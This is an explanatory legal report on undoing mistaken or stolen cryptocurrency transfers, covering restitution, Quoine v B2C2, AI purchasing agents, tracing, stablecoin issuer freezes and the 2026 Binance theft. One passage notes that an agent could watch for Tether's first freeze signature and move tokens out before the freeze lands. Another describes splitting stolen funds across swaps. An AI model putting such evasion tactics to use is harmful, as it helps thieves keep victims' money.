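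The trading agent Lobstar Wilde similarly lost track of the tokens it already owned. Its principal, Nik Pash, didn't know the transfer was happening, so he had no belief about it. But he presumably assumed that the agent would send only small tips, and a court could treat this general assumption as the mistake.

The transfer was also a gift, and English courts are more reluctant to undo gifts than other payments. Since *Pitt v Holt* (2013), they have required a mistake serious enough to make it unjust for the recipient to keep the gift. Sending $441,000 of tokens instead of a tip of about $300 would very likely qualify.

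How much Pash could recover would depend on what the recipient knew. An honest recipient who sold the tokens for $40,000 could argue that they owed only about that much, minus the intended tip. They might owe even less if they had spent some of it on medical treatment they couldn't otherwise afford. A recipient who realised the mistake before selling could owe much more. It would be hard to honestly believe that someone meant to give more than a thousand times what was requested, although promoters do sometimes give away large amounts of tokens. The people who bought the tokens from the recipient could probably keep them as good-faith purchasers.

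In a comparable case, a company called Copytrack accidentally sent an investor ether worth about C$400,000 instead of the token it had created. The investor transferred the ether to other people. In 2018, a Canadian court let Copytrack trace and recover it, without deciding exactly what kind of property ether was.

### When there is a contract

Restitution is much harder if the agent bought something, because a valid contract entitles the seller to keep the payment. The purchase of the $1,000 chair in the earlier example is therefore harder to undo than a mistaken tip of the same amount.

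A user could try to escape the contract by arguing that the agent had no authority to make it. Shaw discusses an agent that ordered a $50 pizza after its user posted "I want some pizza", and asks whether the user would also have expected it to spend $200. Shaw suggests that English law might not bind the user to a purchase that exceeded the agent's authority, unless the user later accepted it with full knowledge of the facts. This argument treats the AI, or the company providing it, like a human agent. A court that treats the software as a tool would probably consider the order the user's own. An honest seller could also argue that the user had made the agent appear to have authority.

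A claimant can rescind the contract if the seller made a false statement that led to the purchase. But when an AI agent makes the purchase, it may be the only one that read the statement. Coyle observes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that legal ideas of deception assume human judgment. Courts could solve this fairly easily by treating a lie to someone's software as a lie to that person. Otherwise, sellers could lie to agents without risking rescission. The UK's Fraud Act already lets criminal courts treat a false statement submitted to a machine as a representation.

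### Quoine v B2C2

Canceling a contract over a mistake is much harder when the other side did nothing to cause the mistake. In the leading case on automated trading, Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which kept prices available to buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and over the next six days the existing orders ran low.

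On 19 April, Quoine's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as short of collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then, that price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program needed a fallback price to keep running in an empty market. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set the fallback at 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

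Under Quoine's terms, completed orders were irreversible. In a separate warning on its website, Quoine reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that the warning wasn't part of the contract. Quoine therefore argued that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake.

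In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), nobody on either side knew about the trades as they took place. The Singapore Court of Appeal held, by four judges to one, that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority could ask why the programmer had chosen that output. They asked whether Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. They would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

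The majority accepted that Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program running and protect his firm, without thinking in detail about who might accept it. It also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2. The trades were therefore valid, Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them, and a restitution claim would also fail. B2C2 didn't get the bitcoin itself, because the trial judge had limited it to damages after bitcoin's price rose sharply.

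Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Boonen had practically answered that question when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let the reversal stand, since B2C2 had not suggested that it would do any harm beyond taking away the windfall.

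The majority's approach provides certainty, because traders who leave decisions to software know they can't escape a contract merely by showing that a person would have rejected it. But Mance's approach gives a fairer result here, because anyone could have seen at the time that a price 250 times the market rate was a mistake.

### Applying the test to AI agents

The majority in *Quoine* limited its test to deterministic programs. An AI agent can respond differently to the same request, and nobody writes a rule for each purchase it might make, so it is unclear whose knowledge would count. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the trade, and the principal may have told the agent only to make money. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* adds that the developer and the user may want different things. For example, a developer might design an agent to favour shops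 that pay the developer.

If courts apply the test literally, they will usually find that nobody knew about the mistake. Suppose a shop lists an $800 phone for $8, and an agent writes in its log that the price is probably an error before ordering 500 of them. A human buyer with the same reasoning would probably lose the phones. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), the same Singapore court refused to enforce orders for printers listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854 because the buyers knew about the mistake. The agent's log shows similar reasoning, but it isn't a person whose knowledge the law automatically attributes to the principal.

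*Quoine* leaves courts some room to avoid this result. The majority was willing to consider what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract, and it didn't require a programmer to have foreseen the precise mistake. A principal who told an agent to look for pricing errors would therefore have difficulty keeping the phones, while one who asked it to find bargains would have a better defence.

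Mance's test works better for AI agents because it doesn't depend on what anybody foresaw. The agent's log would be useful evidence of how obvious the mistake was, even if a court refused to say that the software knew anything. But the test won't help every principal whose agent makes a bad deal. A reasonable seller wouldn't suspect a mistake when a buyer pays $1,000 for a $1,000 chair.

### Electronic contracting rules

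In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets electronic agents form contracts even if no person knows the terms. Its official commentary, written in 1999, calls an electronic agent a tool and says its user is generally responsible for the results. The commentary says that software may someday learn and act autonomously, and suggests that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to reflect those abilities.

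Section 10(2), described earlier, covers people who make an error while dealing with someone else's automated system. It wouldn't help with one of Proskauer's examples, in which a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. The section is also of little use for undoing data purchases, because a buyer who has already benefited can't use it, and the commentary treats access to information as a benefit.

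Section 10(1) might be more useful to agents' users. It applies when the two sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, including errors by machines. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can escape the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose a seller agrees to check every order against the buyer's signed spending limit but skips the check and accepts a $1,000 order when the limit is $200. The buyer could argue that the order isn't binding. This argument might fail, because the section concerns errors in transmissions between the parties, and the agent may have accurately transmitted a bad decision. If section 10(1) doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does.

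UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade law commission, deals more directly with unpredictable software in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person using it, unless the parties have agreed on another method, and a surprising result doesn't change this. Under the optional article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if:

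- the user could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Article 8 would have weakened B2C2's case, because Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and a reasonable trader would have realised this. But any agreement between the parties overrides article 8, so B2C2 could still have argued that the customers had accepted Quoine's rule that completed orders were irreversible.

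Article 8 would not help the buyer of the $1,000 chair, because the seller didn't know about the $200 limit. It would be more useful if a seller had manipulated the agent, since UNCITRAL's guide includes third-party interference and programming errors among the causes of unexpected actions. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and countries can leave out that article.

### Tracing through pooled wallets

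A recipient may have exchanged the property for something else by the time a claimant finds them. If a thief swaps $10,000 of stolen USDC for ether, the claimant can trace the USDC into the ether and claim the ether instead. If the ether has doubled in value, the claimant can usually take the gain.

Tracing is harder when the thief mixes the victim's money with other people's. Suppose a wallet receives 100 USDC from a stranger, then 100 from a victim, and then sends 100 to an exchange. Under first in, first out, none of the victim's money went to the exchange. Under last in, first out, all of it did. If each withdrawal is treated as a proportionate share of both deposits, half of it did. The ledger is the same in all three cases, so the result depends only on the method. The investigators in *Wilden* used last in, first out.

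The claimant in *D'Aloia* said that fraudsters had taken about £2.5 million in stablecoins from him. He tried to trace 46,291 USDT, the dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, into a deposit of 400,000 USDT at the Thai exchange Bitkub. The judge accepted that a claimant could use any sound tracing method supported by proper evidence, but he found no proof that any of the claimant's money had reached the account. Cooley's *D’Aloia v. Persons Unknown & Others* quotes the judge describing the claimant's expert evidence as "chaotic and, ultimately, contradictory".

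Bitkub's defences of good-faith purchase and change of position would not otherwise have protected it. The judge rejected both because Bitkub knew about suspicious activity on the account and had repeatedly let the customer exceed its withdrawal limits. He also thought Tether might have records that could be used to trace particular tokens through a mixture, but nobody had tried to use them. Future claimants should ask the issuer for any such records early.

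A claimant who traces stolen tokens to an exchange may still be unable to recover them. In *Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown* (2023), the claimant obtained an injunction over stolen USDT traced to Binance. RPC's *D'Aloia* explains that Binance sweeps deposits into pooled wallets and treats them as part of its general assets. Since the customer receives a credit for the deposit, the exchange can argue that it bought the tokens in good faith. The judge lifted the injunction because the claimant had not told the court about this possible defence. The claimant can instead pursue the credit in the thief's account, but only if the thief hasn't withdrawn it. Reed Smith notes that the *Wilden* judgment didn't address whether HTX had pooled the coins after receiving them, so the same issue could arise there.

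An agent that makes thousands of small swaps would leave a much more complicated trail. Suppose $10,000 of stolen money passes through ten pools, and the fund containing it doubles each time by mixing with an equal amount of other people's money. The victim ends up with a claim to about 0.1% of a $10.24 million fund. The trail would also be hard to interpret without error. If an expert has a 99.9% chance of interpreting each swap correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 1,000 swaps in a series right is only about 37%.

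Fees limit how often a thief can swap the same money. At 0.3% per swap, a common fee on automated exchanges, 1,000 consecutive swaps would use up about 95% of it. But an agent could split the money into 1,000 parts and swap each once, paying only 0.3% overall plus network fees. Tracing software could follow these swaps almost as quickly as the agent made them. The claimant would still need an expert to explain the tracing method to a judge.

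### Transfers before insolvency

The payer's creditors may have a claim even if the payer made no mistake and intended the transfer to be final. Under the laws of most US states, they can set aside a transfer made to hinder or defraud them, usually for up to four years. They can also recover a transfer without proving that intent if the payer was insolvent and didn't receive reasonably equivalent value. English law has similar rules, but a claim about an undervalued transfer generally requires formal insolvency proceedings unless the creditors can prove that the payer meant to defeat their claims.

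If an operator moves $1 million into an agent's wallet to hide it from creditors, the court looks at why the operator made the transfer, and the agent's involvement makes little legal difference. If an insolvent company's agent spends $50,000 on worthless tokens and no one intended to harm creditors, the rule on equivalent value is more useful. A seller who acted in good faith is normally protected up to the value of what they supplied.

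After a bankruptcy, some payments to existing creditors, called preferences, can also be recovered because they gave one creditor more than its fair share. In the United States, this usually covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or in the year before it for insiders such as directors, whatever the payer intended. In England, the period is six months, or two years for people connected with the company, and a desire to favour the creditor must have influenced the company's decision to pay.

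The English requirement is hard to apply to agents. If a failing company tells an agent to keep its service running, the agent might pay the server bill before anything else. That favours the server company, though the directors may not have wanted to favour it. This question doesn't arise under the American rule, which has exceptions for ordinary business payments and for small totals. Neither rule covers most x402 payments, because the buyer is paying for something it receives immediately rather than settling an old debt.

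### Cancelled stock trades

Stock exchanges' rules let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which they identify mainly by how far the price was from a reference price. Exchanges have used these rules to reverse thousands of automated trades without investigating what the programmers believed. Traders accept the rules in advance, and exchanges have records of both sides of every trade.

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that these prices came from "stub quotes", extreme offers that trading firms posted to meet their duty to keep quoting prices, without expecting anyone to accept them. B2C2's fallback price was similar, but the outcome in 2010 was very different. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m.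 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40.

FOW puts the total at more than 20,000 cancelled trades in over 300 securities. The SEC, the US markets regulator, had earlier counted 286 equity securities. Many trades at badly depressed prices remained valid because they fell just inside the 60% cut-off. SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* cites reports that the lack of clear guidelines and the unexplained cut-off added to investors' confusion. The exchanges then adopted more specific thresholds. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, the threshold for shares priced at $25 or less was 10%. For incidents involving 20 or more stocks, it was 30%.

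The new rules faced a severe test on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the error disrupted trading in over 100 stocks and cost Knight $440 million in 45 minutes. The SEC later put the losses at more than $460 million and the number of shares traded at 397 million, according to Courthouse News.

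| | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Buyers disappeared across the market | One firm's faulty software |
| Threshold for cancelling | 60%, chosen afterwards | 30%, set beforehand |
| Trades cancelled | More than 20,000, in over 300 securities | Only those beyond the threshold, in six stocks |
| Who bore the remaining loss | Investors whose trades stood | Mainly Knight |

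Knight lost about $1.16 per share traded, so most of its trades were at fairly ordinary prices. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, refused to stretch the cancellation rules and saw no reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes". Her refusal was harsh on Knight's shareholders, but the firms on the other side had traded at plausible prices and had no reason to expect cancellation. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate safeguards.

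Cancelling a trade can also hurt people who relied on it. Suppose a share falls from $40 during a crash, and a trader buys it at $15 and sells it at $20. If the exchange cancels trades made at least 60% below the $40 price, it cancels the purchase but not the sale. The trader still has to deliver a share and may have to buy one for $40 after the market recovers, losing $20. Exchanges therefore need to cancel trades quickly and publish their thresholds in advance.

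Price thresholds would work well for some agent transactions. They would have caught the *Quoine* trades without years of litigation over Boonen's state of mind. But they would miss the $1,000 chair and the thousands of mistaken 32-cent payments in the earlier example, because the prices are normal. These errors are more like Knight's. Stock exchanges also had time to cancel trades before the shares and money changed hands, because US share trades took three business days to settle in 2010 and 2012. Once a stablecoin payment is complete, the money has already moved.

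### The case for arbitration

In *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, an April 2026 announcement, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) argue for building legal procedures for agents before disputes reach the courts. The announcement presents a paper by AAA-ICDR's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply rules that weren't designed for AI agents, with expensive and inconsistent results. They don't think ordinary market development will solve this, and they want the companies building agent commerce to develop the missing rules with the institutions that support it.

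The AAA sells dispute resolution, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but *Quoine* supports it. That dispute took almost three years to reach a final ruling on liability, and a properly agreed rule on extreme prices could have settled it in a day. For agent purchases, a similar agreement could specify which records both sides must keep, what counts as an error, and how soon the buyer must complain. An arbitrator could then decide any cases the rules didn't settle. Arbitration awards are enforceable in more than 170 countries under the New York Convention, which helps when the buyer and seller are in different countries.

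Arbitration works only between parties who have agreed to it, which excludes thieves and most strangers who receive money by mistake. It can also leave consumers worse off if the agreement bans class actions, as Wells Fargo's terms do. If a faulty agent takes $5 from each of a million users, very few will file individual claims. A fair procedure would need to let users combine identical claims, or require the company responsible to refund everyone affected once an arbitrator finds a shared error.

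## Freezing and recovering cryptocurrency

No procedure can cancel a cryptocurrency transfer once it is final. But somebody can often block the recipient's next transfer, and a few companies and committees can take an asset back without the recipient's private key. Whether either is possible depends mainly on what the asset is and where it has gone.

In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that by 3 November Binance counted about $2.85 billion, or 45%, as frozen or intercepted. Nearly all of that was in stablecoins.

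### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin is a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and balances. When a holder signs a payment, the contract lowers the holder's balance and raises the recipient's. The contracts behind the two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, also contain a blacklist that only the issuer can edit. Basis Desk's *How Stablecoin Issuers Freeze On-Chain Addresses* (2026) explains that the contract won't transfer tokens from an address on the list. The holder still has the key, and the ledger still shows the balance.

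Tether's contract on Ethereum checks only whether the sender is blacklisted, so a blacklisted address can still receive USDT but can't spend it. Circle's contract checks both the sender and the recipient. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that neither blacklist affects other assets in the same wallet. A thief who has swapped half the stolen USDC for ether loses access only to the other half.

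Tether's freezes have also been delayed because several keyholders must sign each one. The first signature appeared on the public ledger before the freeze took effect, so a holder who was watching could move the tokens in time. AMLBot, a compliance software firm, estimated in 2025 that about $78 million had escaped this way since 2017. An agent could watch for that first signature around the clock.

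A freeze only stops the tokens from moving. To return the value, Tether can destroy the blacklisted tokens and create the same number at the victim's address. The total supply doesn't change, so Tether needs no extra reserves. Circle's contract has no equivalent function, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Circle could still create new tokens for the victim and leave the old ones frozen forever, but it would want to be sure that no court would later make it redeem both sets.

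### Getting frozen tokens back

Torpey (2026), in *Stablecoin Giant Tether Reportedly Sought a 20% Cut to Return Stolen Crypto*, reports that issuers froze roughly $9 billion between January and 20 November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Tether accounted for over $7 billion of it. The same article reports that Tether says it has reissued $1.2 billion in its whole history, to victims and law enforcement combined. The gap shows that freezing funds does not mean victims get them back, but it doesn't measure how many victims are waiting, because some of the remaining money belongs to criminals or is evidence in open cases.

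The Singaporean exchange Bittok lost $50 million to hackers in June 2020. Tether froze some of the stolen USDT, but more than six years later Bittok's owner still hasn't received the frozen tokens. A lawyer for Tether told the owner about a 20% "reissuance fee". Tether hasn't announced that rate as a general policy, but people involved in other recoveries described the same kind of fee and said the tokens arrived in instalments. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said that paying in instalments protects the company if another claimant appears, and that no law specifies what it must do.

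Tether publishes a fee for recovering tokens sent by mistake to an unsupported address or contract, an error an agent could easily make. It may charge 10% of the amount or $1,000, whichever is greater. A principal whose agent misdirects $2,000 could get back only $1,000, and someone trying to recover $40 would have no reason to apply because the fee could exceed the amount. The service doesn't cover USDT sent to the wrong person.

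An issuer can also compensate victims without freezing anything. In April 2026, hackers took $285 million from Drift, a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain. Tether then put up $127.5 million in loans and grants to support Drift's recovery (Fortune, 2026). Drift's customers had no right to this money, and Tether helped them for its own commercial reasons.

### How long a freeze takes

Chowdhary's timeline of the Binance theft shows how fast issuers can act when everyone is trying.

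| New York time, 29 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 p.m. | Hackers start emptying Binance's wallets |
| 4:38 p.m. | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security group SEAL, contacts Tether |
| Before 5:08 p.m. | Tether and Circle start freezing tokens |
| 5:15 p.m. | Binance publicly acknowledges a possible security problem |
| 5:18 p.m. | Circle's chief executive announces that it has frozen over $800 million |
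| About 5:25 p.m. | Tether's chief executive announces that it has frozen over $1.5 billion |

It took a little over half an hour to notice the theft and less than half an hour more to decide and act. An outside researcher raised the alarm before Binance had commented publicly. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that both issuers acted at the request of Binance and the US government. Circle's total later rose to about $1.1 billion.

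By contrast, Drift's thieves moved more than $280 million in USDC over about six hours, in more than 100 transactions, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*. In September 2026, Tether and Circle froze about $318,000, less than 0.1% of the roughly $388 million that hackers took from the exchange Bitget. According to the tracing firm Elliptic, about 3% of the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit in 2025 was frozen, compared with 44% for Binance.

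Issuers' faster response explains only part of this improvement. Most of what Bybit lost was ether and related tokens, which Tether and Circle can't freeze, while Binance's thieves left more than $2.5 billion in stablecoins for about an hour. Future thieves will probably swap stablecoins sooner for tokens that issuers can't freeze. The Binance theft also got immediate attention because it was so large, and someone whose agent loses $500 is unlikely to get the same response.

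### Freezing without a court order

Circle used to freeze tokens only when the law compelled it to. Nine days after the Drift theft, it defended this policy in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) against critics who thought it should have intervened. It argued that the same restraint protects every USDC holder from arbitrary or political interference. It also accepted that the law was too slow, and asked for a safe harbour that would legally protect issuers that act quickly against theft.

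Under Circle's old policy, Weeks and Kharif write, the tokens could be gone by the time a judge made an order. In May, Circle changed the wording on its website so that an order from a government authority was enough, and in October it froze Binance's stolen USDC within about an hour. Tether has long acted on informal requests, though critics say it does so inconsistently, sometimes letting suspicious tokens go and sometimes freezing them indefinitely.

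The US law on this is the GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, which takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest. It lets companies issue payment stablecoins only if they can carry out a "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn or block tokens, and do so when they receive one. The order must:

- come from a court or an authorised federal agency, under federal law;
- identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity;
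- be open to review or appeal.

A foreign order like the one in *Wilden* presumably doesn't qualify by itself. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, notes that the Act requires issuers to be able to freeze but doesn't require them to respond to a hack in real time without an order. The Act doesn't forbid voluntary freezes either, so issuers still have to decide for themselves whether to freeze without an order. In July 2026, regulators were still writing the detailed rules, which may add to issuers' duties on sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, wants issuers to go further and block high-risk addresses automatically.

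The economist Michel Santi (2026) objects in *Crypto* that issuers now run a private justice system with no judge and no deadline, and that they earn interest on the frozen money. At a 4% return, Tether and Circle would earn about $290,000 a day on the tokens they froze after the Binance theft. Issuers also keep the interest on unfrozen tokens, so a freeze doesn't increase their daily income, but it does prevent redemptions that would end that income.

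Santi is right about the missing deadline. Requiring an order before every freeze would have let most of Binance's stablecoins escape, but the order could come after the freeze. A law could protect good-faith freezes that expire unless a court or agency confirms them, like the short holds on exchange accounts suggested earlier. Issuers would have good reason to support it, because they now risk a lawsuit if they freeze funds and public anger if they wait.

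A court later became involved in the Binance case because the companies holding the tokens wanted an order before they would return them. On 18 November, Binance announced that it had obtained one in Abu Dhabi. Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026) reports that 18 companies, including Circle, had to keep the tokens frozen until a hearing in December. Tether, which wasn't among them, was negotiating separately over about $1.5 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). The US Justice Department has also asked a court to order the forfeiture of more than $1 billion of the stolen funds, so Binance can't simply collect its money.

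### Wrongful freezes

A blacklist works on addresses, not on individual tokens. If someone with $50,000 in USDC accepts another $100 from a stranger who turns out to be a thief, the issuer can freeze the $100 only by freezing the whole address. Daodu warns that this can happen to people who have done nothing wrong, for example after a private trade.

Legal process doesn't prevent mistaken freezes. CryptoSlate describes Circle's record in spring 2026 as "slow on theft, sweeping on civil process", because Circle had frozen legitimate accounts days before the Drift thieves moved their USDC without being stopped. An issuer that receives an overbroad order may find it safer to obey than to investigate each address.

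Companies often can't tell why their stablecoins were frozen. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026), by BlockSec, a blockchain security firm that sells help with the problem, says that noticing a freeze is easier than responding to it. The company has to find out which deposit triggered the freeze, whether the suspect tokens have reached its main treasury, and what evidence the issuer will accept.

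Businesses that run agents are especially exposed to freezes. If a platform funds all its agents from one treasury address, blacklisting that address could stop them from getting more money. An agent that sells data also can't usually refuse a payment, since anyone can send tokens to a public address. Someone could send it a few dollars' worth of stolen tokens to get its address frozen. Using separate addresses for receiving and spending would limit the damage, as long as the business checks deposits before combining them with its other funds.

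### Exchanges

An exchange can refuse to release any asset it holds for a customer, including bitcoin and ether. This makes exchanges the most important place where coins with no issuer can be stopped. After the first hour of freezes, Ari Redbord, TRM Labs' policy head, said that recovering more of Binance's money depended on finding it at exchanges in time (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

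An exchange can freeze stolen cryptocurrency only if the thief sends it there. Hackers who took about $100 million from the Horizon bridge in 2022 swapped the stolen tokens for 85,837 ether on an automated exchange and sent over 98% of what they stole through Tornado Cash, a mixer. Digital Money Box's *Binance and Huobi Freeze $1.4 Million in Crypto Linked to North Korea* reports that the two exchanges eventually froze $1.4 million, about 1.4% of the loss. Huobi now operates as HTX, the exchange that ignored Stephen Wilden's court order, so an exchange's help in one case doesn't guarantee its help in another.

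Thieves can also swap currencies through networks that don't hold accounts for them. After the Bybit theft, the hackers quickly converted some of the assets to bitcoin and other currencies and spread them over thousands of addresses, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The thieves who stole from Binance used THORChain, which its supporters call unstoppable. Torpey reports that critics disagree, because THORChain halted trading after it was itself robbed in May, and that they think its operators could do more about money stolen from others. The critics are probably right, though halting the whole network for hours also blocks every honest user.

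### Validators and councils

The people who run a blockchain can sometimes override a balance on it. Validators are the computers that check and approve transactions, and a transaction does not go through if enough of them ignore it. On 22 May 2025, an attacker exploited an arithmetic flaw in Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, to take about $223 million. The attacker moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators blocked transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze the other $162 million.

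A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake (the tokens that determine their voting power), so validators with a little over a third can block one. Recovering the money required changing the network's software to allow a transfer that the attacker hadn't signed. Validators and the people who had staked tokens with them voted on the change, and by 29 May about 91% of the stake had approved it. The money went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm, and a loan from the foundation helped cover the rest of the loss.

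In July 2016, Ethereum recovered about 3.6 million ether that an attacker had drained from an investment fund called The DAO. Most users adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Ethereum hasn't repeated this, and getting agreement would be very difficult now that it is so much larger.

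Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, meaning that it processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. It has a Security Council of 12 elected members, and any nine can order an emergency change. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) explains how the council took 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from the Binance thieves:

1. The council temporarily replaced the program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum.
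2. The new version let it name the thieves' address as the sender without a signature.
3. It sent two transfers from that address to a wallet that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can open.
4. It restored the original program.

All of this happened in one Ethereum transaction. The forced transfers also used up the address's next transaction numbers, so any transactions the thieves had signed in advance with those numbers became invalid.

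Similar powers are common among layer-2 networks, which include Base, the busiest network for x402 payments. The tracking site L2BEAT found that 79 of 83 layer-2 networks can change their software without giving users time to leave first. But the bodies that hold these powers have intervened only after thefts of many millions of dollars. No council will gather nine signatures over an agent's mistaken 32-cent payment, and users would have good reason to leave a network whose council did.

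### KelpDAO

The Arbitrum council first used this power in April 2026. KelpDAO issued a token called rsETH that represented ether its users had deposited to earn rewards. On 18 April, attackers compromised a system KelpDAO used to move rsETH between blockchains and took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* (2026) reports that they then borrowed a large amount of ether from the lending service Aave, using rsETH as collateral. The losses therefore threatened Aave's lenders as well as people who owned rsETH.

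Late on Monday 20 April, after law enforcement gave them information about the attackers' identity, nine council members voted to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the attackers' reach. The ether was about a quarter of the loss, and Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Locks Hacker Funds After Kelp DAO Bridge Attack* puts the amount still missing at $221 million. The council took more than two days to act, and it succeeded because the attackers had not moved the ether.

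Aave then led a proposal to give the ether to a recovery fund for rsETH. The transfer required a vote of the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs the network. More than 99% of votes cast were in favour.

Before the transfer could happen, a different group of victims claimed the money. They held uncollected terrorism judgments against North Korea worth about $877 million before interest. LayerZero, whose transfer system the attackers had compromised, blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for the attack. Lourdesamy (2026), in *US Court Freezes Arbitrum Hack Funds, Derails DAO Compensation Plan*, reports that a federal court in New York authorised a restraining notice, which forbids anyone holding a debtor's property from transferring it. The creditors' lawyers served the notice, dated 1 May, through the DAO's governance forum.

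The creditors relied on two US statutes that let terrorism victims collect from a sanctioned state's assets, but they still had to show that North Korea had an interest in the ether. A thief doesn't normally become the owner of what they steal, but someone who obtains property through a fraudulent deal, such as a loan against stolen collateral, can own it until the victim cancels the deal. The creditors therefore had a stronger case if the frozen ether came from Aave loans than if it was stolen directly. ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of cryptocurrency thefts, criticised the creditors for using old judgments to claim money that other people had just lost.

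In early May, the ether was still in the DAO's wallet and the court had forbidden anyone to move it. Lee reports in *Arbitrum DAO’s Bid to Return $71.1 Million in Frozen Kelp Hack Funds* that some people feared token holders could be personally liable for voting to move it. That was a reasonable concern, since a federal judge in California had held in 2024 that investors in another DAO could be liable as partners. Some developers suggested having an automated contract distribute the ether so that the DAO wouldn't have to, but a court would probably ask who had set up the contract.

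The council's freeze of the ether gave the creditors somebody to sue. A New York order would have had no effect on the address while the thieves controlled it. Once the DAO controlled the ether, the creditors could treat the DAO like a bank holding a debtor's deposit. Anyone who can freeze an asset, such as an issuer with a blacklist or a developer with a pause key, can expect a court to order them to freeze it or forbid them from giving it back. A freeze stops the thief from moving the money, but other creditors may then compete with the victims for it.

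### What nobody can freeze

The thieves who stole from Binance took 18,270 bitcoin. A week later, the bitcoin was worth about $1.4 billion, and nobody had frozen any of it or any of the stolen ether on Ethereum's main network. Neither currency has an issuer or emergency council that could freeze it, so anyone trying to freeze the coins has to wait until they reach an exchange. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance tried to pursue the bitcoin by sending notice of its Abu Dhabi court orders in Bitcoin transactions. Like the court documents that other claimants have sent to wallets, these notices don't freeze anything.

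Mixers lengthen the wait and make tracing harder. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pool deposits of equal size and let each depositor withdraw to a new address with no visible link to the old one. In May 2020, its developers used a procedure with more than 1,000 volunteers to give up their power to change the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers were using it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts, but the contracts kept running.

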